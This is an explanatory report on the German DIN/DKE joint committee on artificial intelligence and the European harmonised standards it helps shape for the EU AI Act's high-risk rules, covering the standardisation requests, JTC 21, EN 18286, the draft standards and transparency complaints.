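# The DIN/DKE Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Standards for the EU AI Act

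## Why do the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on European standards?

The DIN/DKE joint committee on artificial intelligence, listed by DIN as NA 043-01-42 GA, is the group of experts that forms the German position on AI standards and represents it in European standards work. Its parent organisations are DIN, the German standards body, and DKE, the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technology standards. The committee's work matters because the EU's AI Act sets only broad goals for high-risk AI systems. The technical detail has to come from European standards, which committees like this one help to write.

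The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, requires disclosure for some systems such as chatbots, and sets no special rules for most software. High-risk AI systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, and a system can qualify as high-risk by two routes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, calls one the product safety route. This route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, if those laws already require an outside body to check the product. Software in a medical device is the usual example. The other route covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams.

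In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, also clarifies that, under the product route, AI that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

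Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. In outline:

- Article 9: the provider must run a risk management process over the system's whole life.
- Article 10: the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria, including checks for bias.
- Article 11: the provider must keep technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance.
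- Article 12: the system must log events automatically while it runs.
- Article 13: the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must get the information it needs to use it properly.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system in use and to step in.
- Article 15: the system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level.
- Article 17: the provider must have a quality management system, in proportion to its size.
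- Article 43: the system must go through a conformity assessment, by the provider itself or by an outside body, before it reaches the market.

### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

Article 15 shows the difficulty for an engineer most clearly. It requires the provider to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life, and declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. However, the full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains no figure and prescribes no metric.

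A hypothetical tool screens 1,000 job applications, 50 of them from suitable candidates. If it rejects everybody, it is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95 per cent. A second tool finds 40 of the 50 suitable people but also lets through 60 unsuitable ones. It makes 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 93 per cent, but an employer would still prefer it. The engineer therefore needs to know which measure counts, on what data, and what value is enough, and Article 15 doesn't specify any of these.

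The Commission has since closed part of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which ordered the standards, explains that accuracy means a system's ability to perform the task its makers designed it for. Statistical accuracy, the percentage in the example, is only one possible measure of that ability. This definition means the tool that rejects everybody is not accurate, but it gives no threshold for the other tool.

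*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the same article's robustness and cybersecurity requirements too. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates the items an auditor can tick off from those that need judgement. For example, an auditor can answer yes or no to whether the provider has documented accuracy and error rates, but whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use depends on the context.

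Standards can narrow that judgement but probably not remove it. The Commission asked for standards that require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics and levels. It asked for metrics specific to certain kinds of system only "where justified". Many engineers will therefore get a method for choosing and justifying an accuracy level, but will still have to set the level themselves.

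### The path of a harmonised standard

The EU divided the work this way long before it regulated AI. Under its New Legislative Framework, a law sets the goals and private standards bodies work out how to meet them. The two European bodies involved here are CEN and CENELEC, with CENELEC covering electrical engineering. Their *From Policy to Practice* (2026), training material for officers of the standards committees, lists toys, medical devices and construction products among the fields that work this way. The arrangement relies on accepted good practice that experts can write down. Much of that practice is still new in AI, and the Commission calls the subject matter "technically complex and novel", so the committees have to answer questions that committees in older industries could treat as settled.

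A harmonised standard is a European standard that supports an EU law in this way. It begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision that the Commission drafts and then adopts after consulting the standards organisations and other interested parties. CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse the request, but they cannot attach conditions, for instance about funding. Once they have accepted, only a new request can change the terms. No standard can acquire legal effect under the Act without a request.

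Next, JTC 21, the joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC for AI, drafts the standards. European Commission officials, whom the Commission calls "European Counsellors", attend its meetings to point out quality problems early, but they do not write the text. The drafters may build on an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different goals and definitions from Article 17 of the Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard, EN 18286. It is the first standard to complete the whole process for the AI Act.

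A mature draft goes to public enquiry under the prefix prEN. The Commission may assess it first; CEN-CENELEC mention in their annual report for 2025 that two AI standards were assessed this way that year. During the enquiry, the national standards bodies collect comments and vote. ETUC (2025), the European Trade Union Confederation, explains in the newsletter it helps JTC 21 publish that anyone in a member country may comment, even if they do not belong to their national standards body. The draft of EN 18286 entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), a distributor's catalogue entry. In Germany, DIN (2026) published a German and English version on 20 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April.

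The drafters then revise the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies take a formal vote, in which large countries' votes count for more than those of small ones. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and published it the same month. At that point it was an ordinary European standard that companies could buy and follow, but it had no special status under the AI Act.

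Before a standard has legal effect, the Commission must confirm that it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover and then cite it in the Official Journal of the EU. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, a little under a year after the enquiry began and almost three years and five months after the Commission's original request.

### What the presumption of conformity does not do

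Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that anyone who follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a system complies has to show that it does not. The authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence.

Providers don't have to use the standard. A company can meet Article 15 by its own methods, but it then has to argue from the text of the law alone that they suffice, without a presumption of conformity. This gives the standard considerable weight even though it is voluntary. The EU's Court of Justice acknowledged something similar in March 2024, when it found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, and the Commission cites that judgment in its 2025 request.

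The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows EN 18286, for example, gains a presumption about its quality management but not about the accuracy of its product. CEN-CENELEC teach their committee officers that a harmonised standard need not cover every relevant requirement. Each harmonised standard has an annex, which the Commission calls Annex Z, with a table that matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. For the AI Act, the Commission requires this annex to list the requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part. If a clause only refers the reader to another standard, the annex may not present it as covering what that other standard deals with. If the standard and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails.

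Even with the presumption of conformity, a provider still has to complete the conformity assessment under Article 43, during which it can rely on the standard. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added. Since the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, without using the AI standards, if it fulfils certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

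### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission has issued two requests for AI standards. It adopted the first, C(2023)3215 or M/593, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The second, C(2025)3871 or M/613, dates from 23 June 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes M/613 as an amendment. That is accurate for the standards work but not legally, because Article 4 of the new decision repeals the old one.

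The Commission said it replaced the earlier request because the request had to match the Act's final wording and because the work was badly behind schedule. Both requests cover the same ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. These correspond to the articles listed above, except that technical documentation under Article 11 gets no standard of its own. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, particularly the one on quality management.

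Each request has an expiry date, which for the 2025 decision is 28 February 2027. CEN-CENELEC warn in their training material that after that date there is no legal framework for offering standards to the Commission. Any standard not ready by then would need an extension, which again means a new request. The Digital Omnibus obliges the Commission to issue another request in any case, for standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and the product laws listed in Annex I at the same time.

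Both existing requests cover only high-risk systems. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had requested no standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission instead points their developers to a code of practice, which, unlike a harmonised standard, brings no presumption of conformity.

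### JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 on 1 June 2021. Its members are the national standards bodies, through which more than 300 experts from over 20 countries take part, according to CEN-CENELEC. The Danish standards body runs the secretariat. The committee has five working groups: a strategic advisory group (WG 1) and groups for operational aspects (WG 2), engineering aspects (WG 3), foundational and societal aspects (WG 4), and cybersecurity (WG 5). EN 18286 came from WG 2.

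Some of JTC 21's documents do not serve the AI Act. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026. They include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable AI, neither of which is among the ten subjects of the request.

Sebastian Hallensleben chaired JTC 21 in 2024 and was still its chair in August 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). He appears to have changed employers since 2024, when he was at VDE, the German electrical engineering association that runs DKE. On its page for a September 2026 forum, the conference organiser Informa Connect lists him as Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, but the biography on the same page still places him at VDE.

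Individuals and companies cannot simply join a working group, because under CEN's rules the national members appoint the experts, except those sent by observer organisations such as the Commission. Someone in Germany who wants to work on the AI Act standards therefore applies in Germany. DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence* page names the joint committee as the German mirror committee, the national group that follows JTC 21, agrees a position on its drafts and sends people to its meetings.

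## Who sits on the German committee, and how does its view reach the European one?

DIN founded the committee in January 2018, more than three years before JTC 21 existed, and made it a joint committee with DKE in 2021. Höhndorf (2023) gives these dates in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* and reports that the committee had more than 100 experts in November 2022. He was a deputy chair at the time and still held the post in 2025.

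The committee set up its first sub-group, on AI quality and test methods, in March 2022. Its work included DIN/TS 92004, a German specification that describes a risk scheme for the whole life of an AI system. By July 2024 this sub-group was inactive and newer ones had taken over its subjects. The four active sub-groups date from 2024. They were set up because there were too many projects for one group and the experts had different interests, according to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the IT standards committee to which the joint committee belongs.

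DIN published the first edition of its national AI roadmap, the *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, in November 2020 and the second in 2022. Both editions survey which AI standards exist and which are still needed. They are not German positions on particular European drafts, although by May 2023 the joint committee had a temporary group for the roadmap's recommendations.

### Officers and sub-groups

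Peter Deussen chairs the joint committee. He succeeded Tarek Besold, who was still chair in May 2023. DIN and DKE's *Europäische KI-Normung* (2024), the slides of a public webinar, lists Microsoft as Deussen's employer. His three deputies are Lukas Höhndorf, Martin Meyer and Wei Wei. In 2023 Höhndorf managed a programme on conformity assessment for AI at the German company IABG.

The joint committee met eight times in 2025, seven times online and once in Berlin. Its sub-groups met 35 times in total:

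| Sub-group | Leader | Meetings in 2025 | International work it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations and conformity | Wei Wei | 11 | Basic concepts, conformity assessment schemes |
| Data | Martin Saerbeck | 8 | Data |
| Trustworthiness | Lukas Höhndorf | 9 | Trustworthiness, testing of AI systems |
| Applications | Stefan Arntzen and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug | 7 | Use cases, computational methods, sustainability, links to IT security |

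These are the officers as of the end of 2025. The applications sub-group was still active in June 2026, when an international project on human-machine teaming began and DIN listed the sub-group as responsible for it.

Deussen also chairs the DIN committee that covers cloud computing. In 2024, Seyerlein-Klug led the cybersecurity working group, one of five in JTC 21, and Germany also provided JTC 21's chair. These European posts don't show that the German position prevailed, because whoever leads a European group has to find agreement among all the countries in it.

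### The division of labour

The sub-groups review all the drafts. The joint committee only prepares the plenary meetings of the European and international committees and gives its members a place to discuss standards policy. A company that wants to change a clause on training data therefore probably needs a seat in the data sub-group.

The sub-groups follow the structure of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI committee of the worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC. This fits the general policy of DIN's IT standards committee, which gives international work the highest priority and supports European projects where there is a specific European need. However, JTC 21 divides the field differently, so the German committee assigns each European project to a sub-group case by case.

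Deussen's 2024 slides list some of these assignments. Quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, all projects of JTC 21's WG 2, went to the sub-group on foundations and conformity. The engineering projects of WG 3 were split among three sub-groups. The data sub-group took data quality and bias, and the applications sub-group took the accuracy of computer vision (software that interprets images). The accuracy of language processing went to a sub-group that the committee shares with another DIN committee. An engineer interested in accuracy under Article 15 would therefore have had to follow two German groups, one for each European draft.

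Some AI topics fall outside the joint committee's work. A separate DIN committee follows the international work on AI in medicine, and a DKE group follows functional safety, which concerns systems that must not fail dangerously.

### From a draft to a German vote

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is one of the drafts that went to the foundations and conformity sub-group. While WG 2 was still writing the text, the sub-group could discuss it in Germany, and German experts could argue for changes at the European meetings. Everyone else got access to the draft at the public enquiry.

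DIN passes outside comments to the mirror committee, which decides whether to adopt them as German comments. In another field, KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, commented on a draft European standard for drones at stage events, and the German mirror committee for that subject accepted most of its points (KAN, 2026).

Outsiders also need to be quick. In May 2026 a DIN project group on the use of AI in standards work discussed how to comment on prEN 18281, one of the JTC 21 drafts. According to the agenda, DIN's *Einladung zur 3. Sitzung der ANP-Projektgruppe KI in der Normenpraxis* (2026), the group would write its comments in June, combine them in July and send them to the responsible DIN committee in August, but the official deadline was 10 June. The group may have noticed the problem, since the agenda also included agreeing an earlier internal deadline. Still,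 even people inside DIN's network evidently found the timetable tight.

The mirror committee then has to turn its members' views into a single German position. DIN works by consensus, so members try to settle objections rather than outvote each other. The German comments then go to the European drafters.

At the formal vote, Germany can only approve the final text, reject it or abstain. If German manufacturers and trade unions disagree about a clause, the vote doesn't show it. The European vote is weighted in favour of large countries such as Germany, whereas in ISO and IEC every country has one vote. CEN and CENELEC set out the procedure in Part 2 of their Internal Regulations, which are public.

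Even with the extra weight, Germany needs allies to pass a standard. In the 2024 webinar, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, advised companies to look for common ground with colleagues on other countries' committees during the enquiry. A compromise reached then can still change the text, whereas the formal vote only decides whether to accept it.

If the vote succeeds, all the national bodies adopt the standard, including those that voted against it. In Germany it then carries the prefix DIN EN. For example, ISO and IEC published a guide to AI risk management in 2023, which became a European standard in 2024. The German edition, DIN EN ISO/IEC 23894, followed in July 2025 (DIN, 2025). Adoption as a DIN EN standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

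### Experts and delegates

German participants work at the European level in two roles. Delegates attend the plenary meetings of JTC 21, held two or three times a year, and present the position the joint committee has agreed. Experts sit in the working groups, which meet several times a year and sometimes monthly, and contribute their own professional opinion.

If the German committee wants a draft to require a particular test, a German expert in the working group who thinks the test is unreliable may still say so and help write a version without it. But the delegate at the next plenary meeting has to defend the committee's position, even if he or she disagrees with it.

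In practice the roles overlap. According to Deussen's slides, experts' opinions are "mostly" worked out at national level, so a German expert will often repeat what a sub-group has already discussed. A clause drafted by a German is therefore not necessarily a German position, and Germany can influence a text without taking a formal position.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that take part in the work. Their code of conduct also forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes to reveal who else was present or whom those people work for. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

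### Whom the committee represents

In the 2024 webinar, Deussen said that five groups dominated the discussion: civil society organisations, universities and research institutes, the IT industry, consultancies and medical device makers. He appealed to companies from other industries to join, because otherwise the standards might not be acceptable to everyone or affordable to apply. Carmakers, machine builders and banks are absent from his list, though he did not name the missing industries himself.

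His account is useful because he knows the committee well, but he offered no figures and may have been describing JTC 21 as much as the German committee. It also suggests that standards work involves more than the big companies people usually associate with it. He lists civil society organisations first, although he works for one of the largest technology companies. However, he was recruiting businesses at the time, so he had a reason to stress that other groups were already taking part.

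At the same event, Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, the German accreditation body, asked for more people from testing and certification organisations. These organisations will have to check some high-risk systems, and she said there were hardly any scientifically sound test methods for AI models.

Expenses and working time both affect who can take part. An expert who attended every meeting of the joint committee and of the foundations sub-group in 2025 had 19 meetings in Germany, not counting time spent reading drafts or working in a European group. For a large company this is a small part of one employee's job, but a start-up or a charity may have nobody to spare.

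Money also influences what DIN works on. Its IT standards committee treats market relevance as the most important criterion for new projects, and judges this partly by whether the interested parties are willing to provide the resources. The committee itself could not close a funding gap in 2025 and considered giving up its management of the European committee on cybersecurity and data protection.

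Consumers and employees have organisations that can speak for them. DIN's consumer council advises DIN's committees on behalf of private consumers and is one of the bodies that choose members for the steering committee of DIN's IT work. KAN brings together employers, employees, the federal and state governments and the statutory accident insurers, and the federal labour ministry funds it. The council and KAN meet twice a year, and in 2025 they identified AI as a possible subject for joint work.

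Helfer (2025), in *Normung im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)*, an article in the accident insurers' magazine, explains that KAN is interested because many of the standards the Commission requested affect safety at work. KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025) is addressed to the standards committees whose work touches both AI and occupational safety. One of its demands is that the AI Act's risk management standard be compatible with EN ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machines. Otherwise, a manufacturer of a machine that contains AI might have to assess the same danger by two incompatible methods. KAN presented its position to several standards committees but did not name them, so it is unclear whether the joint committee was among them.

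### The complaint about JTC 21

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the EU develops its AI standards. It said that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to ensure:

- publication of the experts' affiliations;
- disclosure by consultants of their interests and clients;
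- publication of minutes and working documents;
- a better balance of interests in the committees.

These proposals were modelled on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025, and the Commission answered in February 2026.

The European Commission replied that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The online platform of JTC 21 shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 judgment on access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts and minutes, because these have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups, saying they would exclude companies that build AI systems and therefore much of the technical knowledge.

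This last argument is strong against a ban on people with commercial interests, but it doesn't justify refusing the request to disclose those interests. An engineer could keep drafting while the public knew which company paid them.

On diversity, the Commission pointed to a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission gave no response rate and no separate figure for each group. The complainant wanted to know whether experts were also consultants with industry clients, and an "independent" expert might be one. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text, since some participants mainly observe. The Commission says, for example, that ECOS, an environmental organisation, seems to monitor the work without actively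 taking part in technical discussions.

The EU funds some of this participation, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work, not only AI. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process, and believe their fragmented participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe.

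European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026 that important questions about transparency remained open (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days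 later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The rules may soon change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. In the negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states can add transparency duties that the Ombudsman could only suggest.

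These findings all concern the Commission and the European process. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no authority over DIN or DKE, and the questionnaire covered JTC 21's working groups, not the German committee. The inquiry therefore doesn't show whether large companies dominate the German committee. DIN's annual report names the committee's officers but doesn't list its members or break them down by interest group.

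## What must the standards contain, and where did German experts shape them?

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects. JTC 21 is preparing more than ten documents because some subjects also need supporting standards. The table lists the main ones; "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article | Main document | JTC 21 group | German sub-group | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | WG 2 | Foundations and conformity | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
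| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | WG 3 | Data | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | WG 4 | Trustworthiness | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | WG 4 | Trustworthiness | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | WG 4 | Trustworthiness | German enquiry ended 7 October 2026 |
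| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | WG 4 | Trustworthiness | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | WG 4 | Trustworthiness | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | WG 5 | Applications | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | WG 2 | Foundations and conformity | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | WG 2 | Foundations and conformity | In development, July 2026 |

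Most of the document numbers come from Portail Qualité's July 2026 list. The later dates come from DIN's catalogue, for example its entry for the human oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German sub-groups for risk management, data, cybersecurity and conformity assessment come from DIN and DKE's July 2024 slides, and the committee may have reassigned them since.

EN 18229, the "trustworthiness framework", used to have two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since divided it into five, but DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes transparency.

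Accuracy and robustness had been a joint project at DIN since May 2025. They are now Parts 4 and 5, and DIN's entries for both list 4 August 2026 as the start date. The drafters can presumably reuse earlier work, but engineers who want to know what "appropriate" accuracy means are still waiting for one of the least advanced standards on the list.

### Why JTC 21 did not simply use ISO/IEC 42001

According to DIN and DKE's slides, the EU rejected ISO/IEC 42001 early on as the quality management standard, although it was the obvious candidate. It was published in 2023, and by July 2024 firms around the world were selling advice and audits based on it. The standard does not fit the Act because it treats risk as uncertainty rather than as harm combined with probability, deals with organisations rather than products, and concentrates on good practice rather than on requirements that an authority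 can measure and enforce.

An invented example shows how much the first two differences matter. A company sells a hiring tool that scores 20,000 applications a year. The tool marks down people with a career break, so 200 suitable applicants a year miss out on an interview. Fixing the fault would cost €100,000.

Suppose the company treats risk as uncertainty about its own goals. Its managers estimate a 10 per cent chance that the fault will become public and cost the company €500,000 in contracts. The expected loss is €50,000, half the price of the repair, so they leave the tool as it is.

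Under the Act's notion of risk, the company has to consider harm to the applicants, and the €500,000 plays no part in the calculation. The probability of harm is 200 in 20,000, or 1 in 100. The harm is a lost chance of a job, and possibly sex discrimination if more women than men have career breaks. If the company decided before testing that at most 1 applicant in 1,000 may lose an interview this way, the tool exceeds that limit by a factor of ten. If the repair cuts the number of people affected to 10 a year, or 1 in 2,000, the tool passes.

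The example slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, since the standard also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects people. But an auditor using it mainly checks whether the company manages its AI in an orderly way, while an authority enforcing the Act has to decide whether this tool was fit to be sold.

The slides' formula for risk, harm times probability, is also a simplification. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, in iTeh Standards' catalogue, defines risk as a "combination" of the two and notes that severity need not be a number. For fundamental rights, severity depends on factors such as how many people are affected, whether the harm can be undone and whether children are involved. A provider can't disregard a grave harm merely because its probability is low.

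ISO/IEC 42001 is nevertheless being adopted as a European standard. DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2025), the project's catalogue entry, lists a start in September 2025 and a German draft that November. Adoption will give companies the same management standard across Europe, but no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. For that, the Commission would have to cite the standard despite the mismatch that led it to request EN 18286.

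The work a company has already done to meet ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful. The draft of EN 18286 has one annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and another that matches them to those of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

### EN 18286 in detail

The draft of October 2025 shows what a provider has to set up, although the published standard may differ in places. For the hiring company, the work would look roughly like this:

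1. List the legal requirements that apply, and decide which AI systems the quality system covers.
2. Write a compliance strategy. It must deal with the quality system itself, the requirements for the AI system, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.
3. For each requirement, choose a way to meet it and document the choice.
4. Give named people responsibility, and make sure they have the skills and resources they need.
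5. Control the design, testing, data, suppliers and later changes of the tool.
6. Watch how the tool performs once employers use it, report serious incidents, correct faults and review the whole system.

In the draft of EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. The hiring tool lacks quality under the draft if its training data breaks Article 10, even if employers love the tool.

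Under the draft, a company can build the new requirements into its existing quality system instead of running a second one. For example, a medical device maker can add them to the processes it already uses to meet ISO 13485, the quality standard for that industry. Small providers can scale the system to their size, provided they keep the level of protection the law requires.

EN 18286 is of limited help with Step 3, because it lists the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 but leaves the technical methods to the other standards. The draft gives providers four ways to meet each requirement: cited harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), other standards, or their own technical solutions.

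Annex ZA, this standard's version of Annex Z, therefore does not cover the hiring tool's accuracy or data. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, links it mainly to Article 17.

The presumption may not formally cover even Article 17. In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which exclude Article 17 because it is a duty on the provider and not a requirement for the AI system. The Commission still requested a quality management standard and cited it, so it presumably expects authorities to accept EN 18286 as good evidence. A provider that wants to rely on a formal presumption for Article 17 should check the exact wording of Annex ZA and of the citing decision.

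Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the decision on 19 October 2026. The first high-risk duties apply more than a year later, so companies have time to build their quality systems around a settled text.

For now, though, they can use it only for the management side. The Commission has cited no AI Act standard for the other nine subjects, so the first of the four options in step 3 is unavailable for them. A company that starts today must use other standards or its own solutions for risk management, data, logging and the rest, and may have to revise its choices later.

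### Risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of EN 18228, uses the methods of product safety and states that it is not for managing risks to organisations. The provider starts from the tool's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies what could cause harm, and estimates the risks. The provider then reduces them and judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

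The main choice is how much risk to accept. The provider must set objective criteria for this, but the draft fixes no acceptable levels. In the invented example, the company set the limit of 1 in 1,000 itself.

The same standard has to work for hiring tools, medical software and exam marking, and no single figure would suit all of them. But a provider that sets its own limit could choose one its product already meets. The draft partly counters this by requiring a policy for setting the criteria and by referring to the state of the art, which it defines as generally accepted good practice, not the newest research. It also has an annex on objective evidence for the criteria. An authority would still have to argue about whether a limit was strict enough.

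### Logging, transparency and human oversight

The trustworthiness framework covers five of the ten subjects. Its logging part requires providers to work out what to log from the dangers they have identified, because JTC 21 wrote the framework for all industries and no single list of events would suit every system.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the logging draft, sets levels of traceability for this purpose, based partly on whether the harm would be irreversible. If it would be, the provider must keep logs long enough for somebody to notice the harm and trace its cause. For example, an applicant may not suspect discrimination until months after a rejection, so logs deleted after a week would be useless. The draft also requires the provider to reconsider over time which events it logs, and has special rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a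 crowd.

This approach avoids logging useless data, but mistakes in the risk analysis carry over into the logs. If the hiring company never thought of career breaks as a problem, it might not log the information that would reveal the problem.

### Data and bias

JTC 21 chose to write two standards for data. One is prEN 18284, which covers the quality and governance of datasets, and the other is prEN 18283, which covers managing bias in AI systems. The titles suggest that the drafters do not see bias as only a data problem.

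The split is sensible. The hiring company's records could be complete and correct and still reflect years in which managers turned down people with career breaks. Or the records could be fair, but the developers could have set the tool to reward uninterrupted employment. Checking the dataset might reveal the first problem but not the second. However, the split also means that a provider has to read two standards together to meet Article 10.

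### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers only attacks that are specific to AI. Its iTeh Standards edition deals with five groups of threats:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks that extract confidential information, such as training data;
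- flaws in the model itself.

For each group, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. The draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards, so it doesn't cover somebody stealing an administrator's password and copying the hiring company's database. This keeps the draft manageable and avoids repeating existing security rules, but a provider that follows it fully could still have a badly protected server.

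The draft also states that AI security techniques are not equally mature for all systems. If a provider can't reasonably apply a particular technique, it may use another and justify this in its technical documentation.

The draft uses the Act's definition of risk, which includes harm to people, but it also defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption, with a note about harm to an organisation. This second definition is close to the one that helped to disqualify ISO/IEC 42001. To connect the two, the draft has the provider feed the results of the security analysis into its general risk management process instead of setting up a second one. The hiring company must then translate "an attacker could alter the scores" into "these applicants could lose an interview".

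### Conformity assessment

The draft on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, was the vaguest of the projects in 2024, when Deussen told a webinar that its content was still unclear. At the same webinar, Susanne Kuch of DAkkS said the Commission had asked for procedures for assessing AI systems and providers' quality systems, as well as criteria for assessors' competence.

In her view, the standard had to fit the existing international system, which already has separate standards for product certifiers, auditors of management systems and test laboratories. Certification bodies would then avoid a completely new set of rules. However, the standard can't supply the tests themselves.

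### What German experts contributed

The clearest German link to a draft is in cybersecurity. In 2024, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug led WG 5, the group that wrote prEN 18282. She was in a position to shape the text, but no source documents a change she made to any clause.

Her own slides give some reason for caution. They listed a new European standard on AI cybersecurity risk assessment alongside the main product standard. The 2026 draft instead has a section on risks and refers the rest to general risk management. The group may have moved away from her plan, or she may have changed it herself. She also complained that too few experts, and too few Germans in particular, were writing text, and added "wer schreibt, der bleibt" (roughly, those who write leave their mark). Her complaint makes a strong German influence on the wording at the time seem unlikely.

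StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports experts in standards work, lists Christian Grafenauer from Germany as a convenor in connection with EN 18286, the quality management standard. WG 2 had a convenor from Luxembourg in 2024, so his title may refer to a smaller group that handled this one project. StandICT.eu's page for the accuracy part also lists Seyerlein-Klug, along with two French experts. These listings show that Grafenauer and Seyerlein-Klug were involved, but not what they changed.

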